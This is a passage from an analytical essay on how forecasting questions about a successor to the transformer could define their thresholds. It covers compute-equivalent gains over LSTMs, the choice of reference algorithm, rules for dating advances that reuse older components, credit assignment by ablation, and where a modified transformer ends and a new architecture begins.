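The disagreement between 7.2 and the larger estimates is only partly a citation error. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published results for about 230 language models, 103 of them transformers, and trained none themselves. In the version they used to assess the transformer, switching to a transformer cuts the reducible loss by a constant fraction, estimated at 4.6%, and both groups of models have the same exponents. Equal exponents imply a constant gain, as shown earlier, and their estimate barely changes with compute, from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. If transformers do have a steeper curve, this model can't capture it, and its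 estimate will be something like an average over the models in the data.

The older networks in the two studies also differ. Most of the non-transformers in Ho and colleagues' data are recurrent networks, but they include other designs, and all were attempts to publish a good result. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately used a plain LSTM that would have been available in 2012, so one would expect a larger gain over it.

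| Gain | What was compared | Compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | Transformers with earlier networks, mostly recurrent | 10²⁵ FLOP | Statistical fit by Ho and colleagues |
| 7.9 | Modern transformer with plain LSTM | Small experiments | Measurement by Gundlach and colleagues |
| 9 | 2017 transformer with Google's 2016 translation system | Each system's own training run | Comparison by Hernandez and Brown |
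| 61 | 2017 transformer with the 2014 Seq2Seq system | Each system's own training run | Comparison by Hernandez and Brown |
| 77 | Transformer with plain LSTM | 2017 levels | Fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues |
| 352 | Transformer under Kaplan's rule with plain LSTM | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues |

The threshold for "as large a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs" could therefore be a factor of 7, 77 or 352. An architecture that cut the compute needed to match a transformer by a factor of 50 would pass the first threshold and fail the other two. A forecaster who thinks that such an architecture is likely, but that a better one is not, should give the milestone a high probability under the first reading of Altman's remark and a low one under the other two.

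Of the three figures, 77 is closest to the ordinary meaning of Altman's remark, because it concerns the time when researchers switched. The 7.2 rests on an assumption that the experiments contradict, and the 352 depends on six more years of growth in compute. But someone could reasonably argue that the transformer's real achievement was its performance at large compute budgets, which would make 352 the right figure, and Altman's wording fits either reading.

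A stated budget is still ambiguous unless it is clear which method it applies to, because the two methods use different amounts of compute to reach the same loss. In the definition of f(C), C is the old method's budget, but the fitted curves come close to Gundlach and colleagues' 352 only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's budget. At that budget, the curve for the early transformer implies a gain of about 1,400, or about 380 after dividing by 3.7 to allow for Kaplan's rule. If 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the LSTM's budget instead, the same curves imply a gain of about 230 before any such allowance, which is about a sixth of 1,400.

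### The choice of reference algorithm

The reference algorithm is the method that a new one is compared against. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate its importance with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters without doing much more arithmetic per token. An ordinary transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, is called a dense transformer.

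The gain of the models in this series over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over a dense transformer stays at two. After the first year, the developers invent nothing and only train larger models. The gain over the LSTM keeps rising because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. Someone who looked only at the gain over the LSTM would wrongly conclude that research was advancing quickly.

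The figure of 0% assumes that mixtures of experts give a constant gain of two, which may be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues took that number from earlier comparisons and didn't test it. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that the gain grows with compute. Their measure, "efficiency leverage", is the compute-equivalent gain under another name. They predicted a gain of over seven at 10²² FLOP and tested the prediction on one pair of models. A mixture of experts that used 0.85 billion parameters per token slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion after both trained on the same trillion tokens.

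That is good evidence that the gain can exceed two, although a single pair of models can't confirm a whole curve. The comparison also differs slightly from the one in the definition, because the number of tokens was fixed and neither model necessarily had the best balance of parameters and text for its budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites another study that estimates a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, so estimates for this technique range from two to 20. If the gain grows, the rate measured against dense transformers is above zero, but it still depends on the reference.

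A question about the successor to the transformer has the same problem. If "transformer" means the 2017 design, a new architecture gets credit for everything that developers have since added to transformers. At about 10²² FLOP, that could include a factor of 1.3 from newer components, 3.7 from rebalancing and two to seven from a mixture of experts. Multiplying these gives roughly 10 to 34, though the true combined gain may be smaller because gains often overlap. It could still easily exceed a threshold of seven, in which case a company could win the bet with a transformer from 2026.

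If the reference is instead the best transformer available on the day of the test, the new architecture has to compete with one that has had years of tuning. The reference would also keep changing while the question was open, and laboratories don't publish their best recipes. A compromise is to use a named recipe published shortly before the question opens.

### How far to trust the estimates

The biggest weakness of the 352-fold estimate is its reliance on extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. If a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is 352 times as efficient as an LSTM, an LSTM would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match it, tens of millions of times more than their largest one used. Nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale, so its scaling curve might flatten, or somebody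 might find a way to keep it steep.

Small errors in the exponents also change the estimate greatly over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in either direction, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. Their estimate of the total gain, originally 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. In every case the transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the total. The ranking of causes is therefore much more reliable than the size of the total gain, which is the number a question's author would want to use.

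In August 2026 Forethought quoted a gain of 91 at 2017 compute from the same paper, but the current version gives 77. A threshold defined as "the gain that Gundlach and colleagues report" would therefore need to specify the version.

Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate as carefully as the transformer's, found that a second layer made the LSTM worse, and left out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it raised the loss. But they say they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. A better training recipe for the LSTM would shrink the transformer's measured gain over it. The experiments also put the transformer at a disadvantage, because the texts were only 128 tokens long. Ho and colleagues note that transformers may show a larger advantage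 on texts of more than a thousand tokens. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

Old baselines are a problem in image recognition too. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also found that smoothing the learning-rate schedule of the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, although it hardly affected their final accuracy.

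Other advantages don't appear in training compute at all. The transformer's parallel training saves time, but a FLOP counts the same whether the chip does it in parallel or in sequence. FlashAttention, which computes attention with less traffic to and from memory, also speeds up training without changing the number of FLOP. Developers care about money too, and dollar cost can fall much more than compute. Hernandez and Brown report that the compute needed to reach the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, fell by a factor of 10, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching it by a factor of 184.

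Some components barely reduce the compute a model needs but make training stable enough that large runs don't fail. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, argue that this was the main contribution of research on model design between 2019 and 2025, because it let developers use amounts of compute that would have broken earlier models. A compute-equivalent gain measured on small models misses this benefit, because small models don't have these failures.

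The measure also leaves out the resources needed to run a finished model. Tian and colleagues' mixture of experts uses 0.85 billion parameters for each token, but all 17.5 billion of its parameters must be held in memory. Reasoning models, by contrast, use extra compute when answering to produce better answers. Someone writing a milestone can add separate conditions on running resources or training time. Combining them all into one number would make the threshold harder to check and easier to manipulate.

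### Does progress come smoothly or in jumps?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that methods progress through long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. This conclusion is disputed, which matters for the threshold because a series of small improvements could reach it without any new architecture.

Ho and colleagues use a model that assumes progress is a smooth exponential. They estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of seven in less than two years, 77 in a little over four and 352 in under six. When they allowed the rate to change once, it differed markedly before and after the start of 2017, but little for other cutoff years. They warn that they had too little data to learn much from this test.

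Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds many improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes one of two times and occasionally one of 10 times. He guessed that together they amount to about four times a year. Steven Byrnes, who quotes him in *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress (v2)* (2026), finds this hard to believe. On his reading, Amodei's numbers imply a gain of at least 3,000 times in seven years. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the rebalancing, the core learning algorithm of transformers has improved by perhaps 10 times since 2018, or about 30% a year. He suspects that Amodei also counts the work of keeping ever larger clusters of chips busy, which others would count as growth in compute.

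Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and Amodei can see results his company doesn't publish. But Byrnes can explain how the exponential arises. Ho and colleagues' method would count the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM as new progress every year, even if developers changed nothing but the amount of compute. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought puts the gain over the LSTM between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

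Anson Ho has since accepted much of this criticism of his own paper. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he says a handful of scale-dependent changes may explain much of the measured progress. He also reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the paper's growth rates could be up to nine times too high, because it treats all laboratories as equally good at any given time. But Ho doesn't consider Gundlach and colleagues' results decisive either, and calls their extrapolation heroic. His best guess, including data and later stages of training, is still that methods improve by about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from two to 50.

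A third explanation is that most of the progress came from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that there were few big architectural changes from 2022 to 2024, although large laboratories have since begun to adopt more of them. Patel and Han tested the idea by combining a model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public training text dataset from each year. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

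Patel and Han's results are more consistent with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they appear. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their experiment couldn't measure the gain from replacing LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't measure the gain from better data because they trained every model on the same text. Both found that changes to transformers since 2017 or 2019 brought modest gains at small scale. Together, the two experiments suggest one large jump in architecture, followed by years in which improving the network mattered less than improving its training text.

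In image recognition, no single invention dominates the 44-fold gain since AlexNet. The first step, to a network called GoogLeNet, brought a factor of 4.3, and the next four record-holders each improved on the last by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.6. Progress in language may be unusual in depending so much on one change, and the next advance could look more like those in image recognition.

For a question meant to identify a new architecture, the safest course is to require that the gain come from one named change, with the training text and, as far as possible, everything else held constant. Otherwise the answer depends mostly on how long the question stays open. At Byrnes's rate of 30% a year, small improvements alone would produce a sevenfold gain in about seven and a half years and a 77-fold gain in about 17.

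### Rules for a threshold

Whatever number an author chooses, the resolution criteria have to fix four things.

1. The reference. The criteria should name a published transformer recipe, including its version and whether it is dense or a mixture of experts. Both sides should get the same training text and a similar amount of tuning.

2. The compute level. The criteria should give a number of FLOP and say whether it is the old method's budget or the new one's. Measurements at two budgets, perhaps a hundredfold apart, would show whether the gain is growing or shrinking. If nobody can afford a test at the stated budget, the criteria need a limit on extrapolation. A limit of ten times the largest experiment would be cautious, and one of 100,000 times would hardly be a limit.

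3. The performance measure. Loss on a fixed set of new text works well if both models cut text into the same tokens, because a different way of cutting changes the loss. Benchmarks are closer to what people care about but can rank the same models differently. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han found that the recipe of GPT-NeoX, a model from 2022, did worse than GPT-2's on a set of ten benchmarks but better on loss. The criteria should also cover the case where the old method levels off and never reaches the new one's performance. The gain is then undefined, or in effect infinite, and it would be odd to count that as a failure.

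4. The margin of error. The author has to decide whether the best estimate must exceed the threshold or whether the whole confidence interval must. The interval should include repeated training runs and reasonable changes to the tuning, since the uncertainty of a curve fit alone is far too small. For the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues get 7.9 from their fitted curves but 5.9 from individual training runs, so with a threshold of seven the choice of calculation would decide the answer.

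Requiring the lower bound of an estimate to meet the threshold makes a "yes" more convincing but can exclude real advances. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer is 7.2, with a lower bound of 3.3, so the transformer would fail this test at a threshold of seven even though its central estimate passes.

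## Handling ideas that existed before the landmark paper

A resolver needs a date for an architecture to say when it beat its predecessor by some factor, and most architectures have several possible dates. The transformer's landmark paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, was published in June 2017. Attention was almost three years old by then, and one researcher says he published a kind of transformer in 1991. If a question's author doesn't choose between such dates in advance, people will argue about them afterwards, when they know which side of the bet each date favors.

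### The parts of the transformer and their dates

Attention was first used in language processing for translation. The first neural translation systems compressed a sentence into a single fixed-length list of numbers and generated the translation from it, so they did badly on long sentences. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio still used one recurrent network to process the original and another to generate the translation. But they let the generating network draw on every word of the original, with weights that it recalculated for each new word.

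Self-attention lets each position in a text draw on other positions in the same text. Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata built it into an LSTM in January 2016. Five months later, Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google published a model that used attention without recurrence. It predicted whether one sentence follows from another, and its basic version ignored word order. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of those colleagues, later co-wrote the transformer paper.

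Two more parts make it possible to train a deep stack of layers. A residual connection adds a layer's input *x* to its output, so that the layer only has to learn a correction *F(x)*:

output = x + F(x)

Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual connections in December 2015 and used them to train image networks of up to 152 layers. Jimmy Lei Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published layer normalisation in July 2016. It keeps training stable by rescaling the numbers inside a layer to a standard range.

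Even translation systems without recurrence already existed. DeepMind's ByteNet (October 2016) and a Facebook system (May 2017) instead used convolutions, in which each position combines information from a fixed window of neighbours.

Vaswani and colleagues made self-attention the main way to move information between positions, without recurrence or convolution. They also ran attention several times in parallel within each layer, which they called multi-head attention. Their standard model had eight heads, each with its own short query, key and value vectors, so different heads could capture different relations between words.

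"Attention Is All You Need" also added the division by √*d* to the attention score, where *d* is the number of entries in each query and key. If these entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance *d*. With *d* = 64, the scores typically differ by 8 or more, so the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position and the gradients become very small. Dividing the scores by √64 = 8 reduces their standard deviation to about 1.

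| Component | Earlier publication | Time before the transformer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention for translation | September 2014 | 2 years 9 months |
| Attention scores from dot products, unscaled | August 2015 | 1 year 10 months |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | 1 year 6 months |
| Self-attention | January 2016 | 1 year 5 months |
| Layer normalisation | July 2016 | 11 months |
| Neural translation without recurrence | October 2016 | 8 months |

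### Schmidhuber's claim to 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, dates the transformer's ancestry much further back. In March 1991 he described what he now calls a fast weight programmer, in which one network continually rewrites the connections of another. At each step the first network produces a key *k* and a value *v* and adds their outer product, a table of every entry of *v* times every entry of *k*, to a matrix *W*:

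Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Applying the matrix to a query *q* gives:

Wₜqₜ = Σⱼ (kⱼ · qₜ) vⱼ

The right-hand side is a sum of values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query, which is attention without the softmax. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber worked out the equivalence in 2021, and Schmidhuber calls the 1991 system an "unnormalised linear transformer".

The algebra is right, but without the softmax the system can store less. The matrix *W* has a fixed size, and Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber themselves point out that it can hold only about as many separate items as a key has entries. With keys of 64 numbers, a 65th item has to interfere with earlier ones. A transformer avoids this limit by keeping every key and value, but its memory use grows with the length of the input. The 1991 system also lacked multi-head attention and the deep stack with residual connections,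 and Schmidhuber tested it only on small artificial problems.

The dispute continues. In December 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a history of attention that credits Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, and Schmidhuber replied by pointing to work from 1991. Who is right may matter to historians of science, but it matters less to forecasters, because both sides can agree that nobody in 1991 had a language model that beat the alternatives. Criteria that require a working system with a stated gain can be applied without settling who came first.

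### Was the transformer a single step?

In *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post, Ruthenis (2025) expects AGI to come from a new idea, probably in the 2030s. The idea might be a slight tweak to LLMs or something completely different. A reader objected that tweaks could pile up until people called the result a new architecture. Ruthenis replied that nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually modifying carriages, and gave the change from fully connected networks (in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer) to transformers as an example of a jump.

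Thomas Kwa answered that researchers had to invent residual connections separately and went through recurrent networks and LSTMs before reaching transformers. He said that, at most, the change from LSTMs to transformers could be called a single step. Another commenter disagreed even with that, because attention was already important in translation three years before the 2017 paper, and the paper itself contained several ideas.

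They also disagreed about performance. One reader claimed that language models had no smooth scaling laws before the transformer. Another pointed to a December 2017 paper in which Baidu researchers found power laws for LSTMs. Kwa added that a graph of perplexity (*e* raised to the loss) over time shows basically no jump when transformers arrive. At most the slope changes, and that might come from a switch in the graph's measure of progress. He gave even odds that the next big architectural innovation would also only change the slope.

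Kwa's account fits the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues fairly well, in which the transformer's lead was modest at small compute budgets and grew at larger ones. A question that required a sudden jump in the best available score could have missed the transformer.

Ruthenis eventually distinguished continuity of performance from continuity of design. Cars replaced horses as the best personal transport, but their design did not develop from horses. A commenter pointed out that early cars were only a little better than horses, so a completely new design can still bring gradual gains in performance. Small design changes can also add up to a large gain. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 21 separate innovations cut the training time by a factor of 15, an average factor of about 1.14 each. None of them would count as a landmark.

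The dispute over whether the transformer was a single step therefore can't be settled without specifying a starting point. The transformer was many steps from a fully connected network, but one or perhaps three from an LSTM translator that already had attention.

### New links among old parts

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark gave the standard account of such cases in 1990, in a paper on why established firms fail. They separate a product's components, each with a core design concept, from the links between them. An innovation can change either, both or neither:

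| | Links stay the same | Links change |
|---|---|---|
| Core concepts stay | Incremental | Architectural |
| Core concepts change | Modular | Radical |

Henderson and Clark illustrate this with a maker of large ceiling fans. A better motor would be an incremental innovation, and central air conditioning would be a radical one. A portable fan would be an architectural innovation, because it has much the same parts (a blade, a motor, a control) in a different arrangement.

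Their main evidence comes from the machines that align patterns on silicon chips. The leading manufacturer lost its place in nearly every new generation, although the components changed little. When engineers at Kasper Instruments, one of these leaders, examined a new machine from its rival Canon, they concluded that Canon had copied theirs, because they looked at the parts and overlooked how Canon had fitted them together.

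Someone who dismisses the transformer because attention is from 2014 makes a similar mistake. By 2016 Google's translation system already had attention and residual connections, wrapped around LSTMs. Vaswani and colleagues took out the LSTMs and let attention do their work as well. That is an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense if attention is the core concept. If the core concept is reading a text step by step, they overturned it, and the innovation is radical. The scheme doesn't say which concept is the core one, so a resolver can't use it to settle a bet. (Their "architectural" also means something narrower than "architecture" does in machine learning, where new operations count too.)

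These cases show that a new arrangement of old parts may be a large advance. The requirement of a new mechanism should therefore be that the candidate uses an operation the reference algorithm lacks, even if that operation has been published before. The transformer meets this requirement against Google's 2016 system, which had no self-attention, even though self-attention was already 17 months old.

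### Four ways to date an advance

An author can choose among at least four rules for the date:

1. First publication of any component. The milestone happens when somebody first publishes a part that the advance turns out to need.
2. First full combination. It happens when somebody first publishes all the parts working together.
3. First demonstration above a threshold. It happens when somebody shows that the combination brings a gain of the required size.
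4. Adoption. It happens when a named product, or a stated share of leading systems, uses the method.

The transformer gets very different dates under these rules:

| Rule | Event | Date | Shift from June 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any component | Fast weight programmer | March 1991 | 26 years earlier |
| Any component | Attention for translation | September 2014 | Almost 3 years earlier |
| Full combination | Transformer paper | June 2017 | None |
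| Gain of 7 | German results in the transformer paper | June 2017 | None |
| Gain of 77 | Fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues | 2025 | About 8 years later |
| Adoption | Google's search engine uses BERT, a transformer | October 2019 | Over 2 years later |
| Adoption | ChatGPT | November 2022 | Over 5 years later |

If someone had asked on 1 January 2015 whether the next great architecture for language would appear by the end of 2018, the answer would have depended on the rule used to date it. Under the component rule, the architecture had already appeared, so the question would resolve on its first day or be void. The combination rule and a threshold of 7 both give a yes, while a threshold of 77 and adoption by Google's search engine both give a no. Unless the question specified a rule, even forecasters who knew the whole future of AI research could not have known which answer would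 be scored as correct.

The component rule is the worst of the four. Every advance contains something old, and if "any component" includes the layers of an ordinary neural network, the rule dates the transformer to before 1969. The combination rule is much better, but researchers combine old parts every week, mostly without much benefit, and it becomes clear only later which combinations mattered. The adoption rule suits economists studying when a method reaches users, but it is less suitable for research because companies can be slow to adopt new methods. When Google replaced its LSTM translator in 2020, it chose a hybrid in which a transformer encoded the original text and a recurrent network still generated the translation.

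A threshold comes closest to what Altman's bet requires, but the evidence can be mixed. Vaswani and colleagues measured quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. From English to German, their smaller model scored 27.3 after training with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Google's 2016 system scored 24.6 with seven times as much compute. From English to French, the smaller model scored 38.1, below the Google system's 39.9. Their larger model scored higher than Google's system with about a sixth of the compute, which is enough to show a sixfold gain in efficiency but not a sevenfold one. A resolver using a sevenfold threshold could therefore have ruled that the German result met it, but would have had no proof that the French result did.

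The threshold rule also has to specify which event sets the milestone's date. Gundlach and colleagues published their estimate of 77 in 2025, but it describes the transformer at the compute levels of 2017. Using the date of the measurement would move the milestone eight years later just because nobody did the experiment sooner. Using the date of the idea would place some milestones too early, since a design from 1991 that was first trained at scale in 2030 would count as an advance of 1991. I would argue that the best date is when developers publish a trained system that passes the threshold, even if the proof that it passes comes later.

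### Would it have happened anyway?

Some questions are about an advance's effects, and answering them requires a comparison with a world without that advance. One example is question 5173 on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will transformer derived architectures accelerate progress in deep learning?* In October 2024, the combined estimate from 71 forecasters was 32%.

A commenter in an online debate about the speed of AI progress declined to make a forecast because the question might already have resolved yes if researchers had been using LSTMs instead of transformers, since papers of the right kind existed. If LSTMs would not have been enough, the answer depends on how much better transformers are, and the commenter found no number for that. The commenter expected transformers to work better than recurrent networks for this purpose, but not to have a large effect on the overall pace of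 deep learning by 2025.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained an LSTM to propose layouts for other neural networks. A program trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy and rewarded the LSTM accordingly. If a transformer had made the proposals, a lenient resolver could have said that a transformer was accelerating deep learning, even though an LSTM could do the same job.

What the forecasters presumably cared about was a difference:

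effect of the method = progress with the method − progress with the best alternative

Nobody can observe the second term for the whole field, but researchers can run the comparison on a smaller scale by giving a transformer and an LSTM the same design task and compute. Question writers should specify the alternative and the required margin, and leave out the pace of the whole field.

If Vaswani and colleagues had never written their paper, somebody else might well have combined the same parts within a year or two, given how many of those parts had appeared since 2014. That would reduce the credit due to the eight inventors but not the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, so it is irrelevant to a question about methods.

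### Sharing out the credit by ablation

Ablations seem to offer a way to divide credit for an advance between its old and new parts. Vaswani and colleagues ran several on their English–German system, which scored 25.8 BLEU on the test set they used for the ablations. It scored 24.9 with a single attention head and 24.6 without dropout. By this measure, dropout, an idea from 2012, contributed more than the new multi-head attention.

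Systems depend on many older parts, so the transformer's use of dropout doesn't make it mainly an advance in dropout. LSTMs used dropout too, so it can't explain why the transformer outperformed them.

The shares also need not add up to 100%. Suppose component A alone cuts the required compute by a factor of 2, B alone by 3, and both together by 12. Removing A from the full system leaves a gain of 3, so A seems to be worth a factor of 4. Removing B leaves a gain of 2, so B seems to be worth a factor of 6. On a logarithmic scale, A's share of the total is log 4 / log 12, or 56%, and B's is log 6 / log 12, or 72%. These shares sum to 128% because each ablation also removes the benefit of combining A and B. Gundlach and colleagues had the same problem when their separate gains multiplied to far more than the total gain.

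If two parts of a method do the same job, their shares of the credit add up to less than 100%. Suppose A alone gives a 5-fold gain, B alone gives a 5-fold gain, and both together give a 6-fold gain. Removing either one reduces the gain by a factor of only 1.2, so on a log scale each gets about 10% of the credit and the other 80% is unassigned.

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley devised a fair way to divide such totals. His method is to add the parts in every possible order and average what each contributes. In the first example, A contributes a factor of 2 when added first and 4 when added second, which averages to 42% of the total on the logarithmic scale. B gets 58%, and the shares add up to 100%. But the method takes a training run for every subset of the parts, or 1,024 runs for ten parts. The result also depends on which changes count as separate parts. Splitting attention into "queries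 and keys" and "values" would give two parts that are useless alone.

A milestone is simpler if it doesn't divide the credit. The resolver can add to the reference algorithm every old part that works in it, then measure how much the complete new method improves on the result. Google's 2016 system already had attention, residual connections and dropout, so the transformer could not have gained credit for any of them in a comparison with that system.

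### Reasoning models as a second case

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company reported that o1 scored 74% on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with one attempt per problem, while its ordinary model GPT-4o scored 12%. The main ideas behind o1 were older, as were those behind the transformer.

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gives a model a few worked examples so that it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The technique raised PaLM's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 18% to 57% without retraining the model.

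Two months later, Eric Zelikman and colleagues turned this into a training method, STaR. The model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and a program keeps the attempts that end in the correct answer. The model trains on those, and the cycle repeats. If the model gets a problem wrong, it is given the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.

Reinforcement learning is older still. A rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992 adjusts the parameters after each attempt in proportion to:

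reward × gradient of log *p*(attempt)

The gradient is the direction of adjustment that makes the attempt more probable. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong attempts contribute nothing to the update, and the model trains only on its own correct solutions. Zelikman and colleagues noted that STaR approximates this kind of learning.

That makes the combination rule hard to apply. A resolver could say that STaR already combined written reasoning, self-training and a form of reinforcement learning in March 2022, or wait for o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. But OpenAI never published the full recipe, so outsiders couldn't check what o1 combined. The component rule gives January 2022, or 1992 if reinforcement learning counts. February 2025 is a reasonable date for adoption, since Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all released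 reasoning models by then.

Ho and Berg calculated for Epoch AI in 2025 that, on some benchmarks, reasoning training improved performance as much as using about 10 times the pretraining compute would. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The estimated gain is slightly larger than the 7.2 times that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the transformer. Under the threshold rule, o1 would therefore have been a large enough advance by the lowest reading of Altman's yardstick, and it is ruled out only because he used the word "architecture".

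The figure leaves out the compute used to answer questions, which is higher for reasoning models because they write much more. Suppose a reasoning model has 100 billion parameters, 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and answers of 10,000 tokens, while a non-reasoning model has 316 billion parameters, ten times the pretraining compute and answers of 500 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, the reasoning model uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer and the other model about 3 × 10¹⁴. After about five billion answers, this difference cancels the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP saved in pretraining. A popular chatbot can reach that number within days, but someone who asks a few thousand very hard questions keeps nearly all of the saving.

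### Wording that survives old components

An author can deal with most of these problems in five clauses:

1. The candidate is a complete trained system. Its date is the day on which its developers first published results for it.
2. The candidate counts only if that date falls after the question opened.
3. The earlier publication of a component, or of something mathematically equivalent to a component, neither resolves this question nor voids it.
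4. The reference algorithm includes every component on a list fixed when the question opened. The candidate must reach the required gain over that reference.
5. If someone had published the whole combination before the question opened, the candidate still counts, provided that no earlier system had reached the required gain.

Suppose a question with these clauses had opened in January 2017, with Google's translation system as its reference. It would not have resolved on attention, because the reference system already used it, and Schmidhuber's 1991 work would not have voided the question. The transformer would have qualified in June 2017 at a threshold of seven if German alone was enough. A similar question about learning methods, opened in January 2023, would not have resolved on chain-of-thought prompting or STaR. It would have resolved on o1, as long as the question's writer accepted Ho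 and Berg's benchmarks and left out the cost of answering.

The fifth clause is the most debatable. It allows an old design to qualify if someone finally makes it work at scale, so a forecast of new *ideas* would be better without it. Keeping it seems right for Altman's bet, though. If a forgotten network from the 1990s beat the transformer by a factor of 77, few people would say he had lost just because the design had already been published.

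## Drawing the line between a new architecture and a modified one

A network that beats the transformer by a factor of 77 can settle Altman's bet only if a resolver decides that it isn't itself a transformer. Developers keep some parts of the 2017 design, alter others and replace a few, and writers of forecasting questions have drawn the line between a modified transformer and a new architecture in at least four places.

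### The borderline cases

A mixture-of-experts transformer is the mildest case. It sends each token through only a few of its many small networks, but its attention works the same way as in a standard transformer.

Linear attention changes more. It drops the softmax and keeps a fixed-size matrix, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to the square of that length.

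Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network that carries a fixed-size state through the text. It has no attention layers. Unlike an LSTM's update, Mamba's is linear in the state, which lets a GPU train it in parallel across the text.

Hybrids combine these layers with ordinary, or "full", attention. Dubach counts Jamba and Qwen3-Next among the hybrids already in use. AI21's Jamba has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has one for every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention.

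Developers keep some full attention because a fixed-size memory loses details. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) tested how well models recall information from earlier in a prompt. A 70-million-parameter attention model did better than a 1.4-billion-parameter model from an attention-free family. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for keeping full attention in some layers.

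Diffusion language models start with a text of blanks or noise and fill it in over several rounds, not strictly from left to right. LLaDA is one such model, and its network is a transformer. Its developers changed the training target and the order in which it produces tokens. The Sequence's *Beyond Transformer* nevertheless presents text diffusion as an alternative to transformers, and names LLaDA, Gemini Diffusion and Mercury as leading examples.

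### Four tests from real questions

Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use* is based on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's question of whether the best AI system will be recognisable as a slight modification of the language models of 2024. A modification counts as slight if the core idea is still recognisable. For example, someone from 2017 would recognise the core idea of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, despite all the improvements since. This standard can be applied to changes that nobody foresaw, and experts are often better at seeing a resemblance than at defining one. Mixtures of experts easily count as a slight modification, since Noam Shazeer and colleagues had already put one between LSTM layers in January 2017.

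The criteria conflict on LLaDA, a diffusion model. It counts as a new architecture under the specific rule for diffusion models but not under the general standard, because a researcher from 2017 who read its code would find a familiar transformer.

The AI researcher Leo Gao set a stricter standard in the Manifold question *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* (SOTA means state of the art). A new architecture had to be at least as different from transformers as transformers are from RNNs, the recurrent networks that include the LSTM. This applies Altman's comparison to design instead of performance, and it keeps minor changes from counting as a paradigm shift. But neither answer applies to a model that is too unusual to recognise as a transformer and still closer to one than an RNN is.

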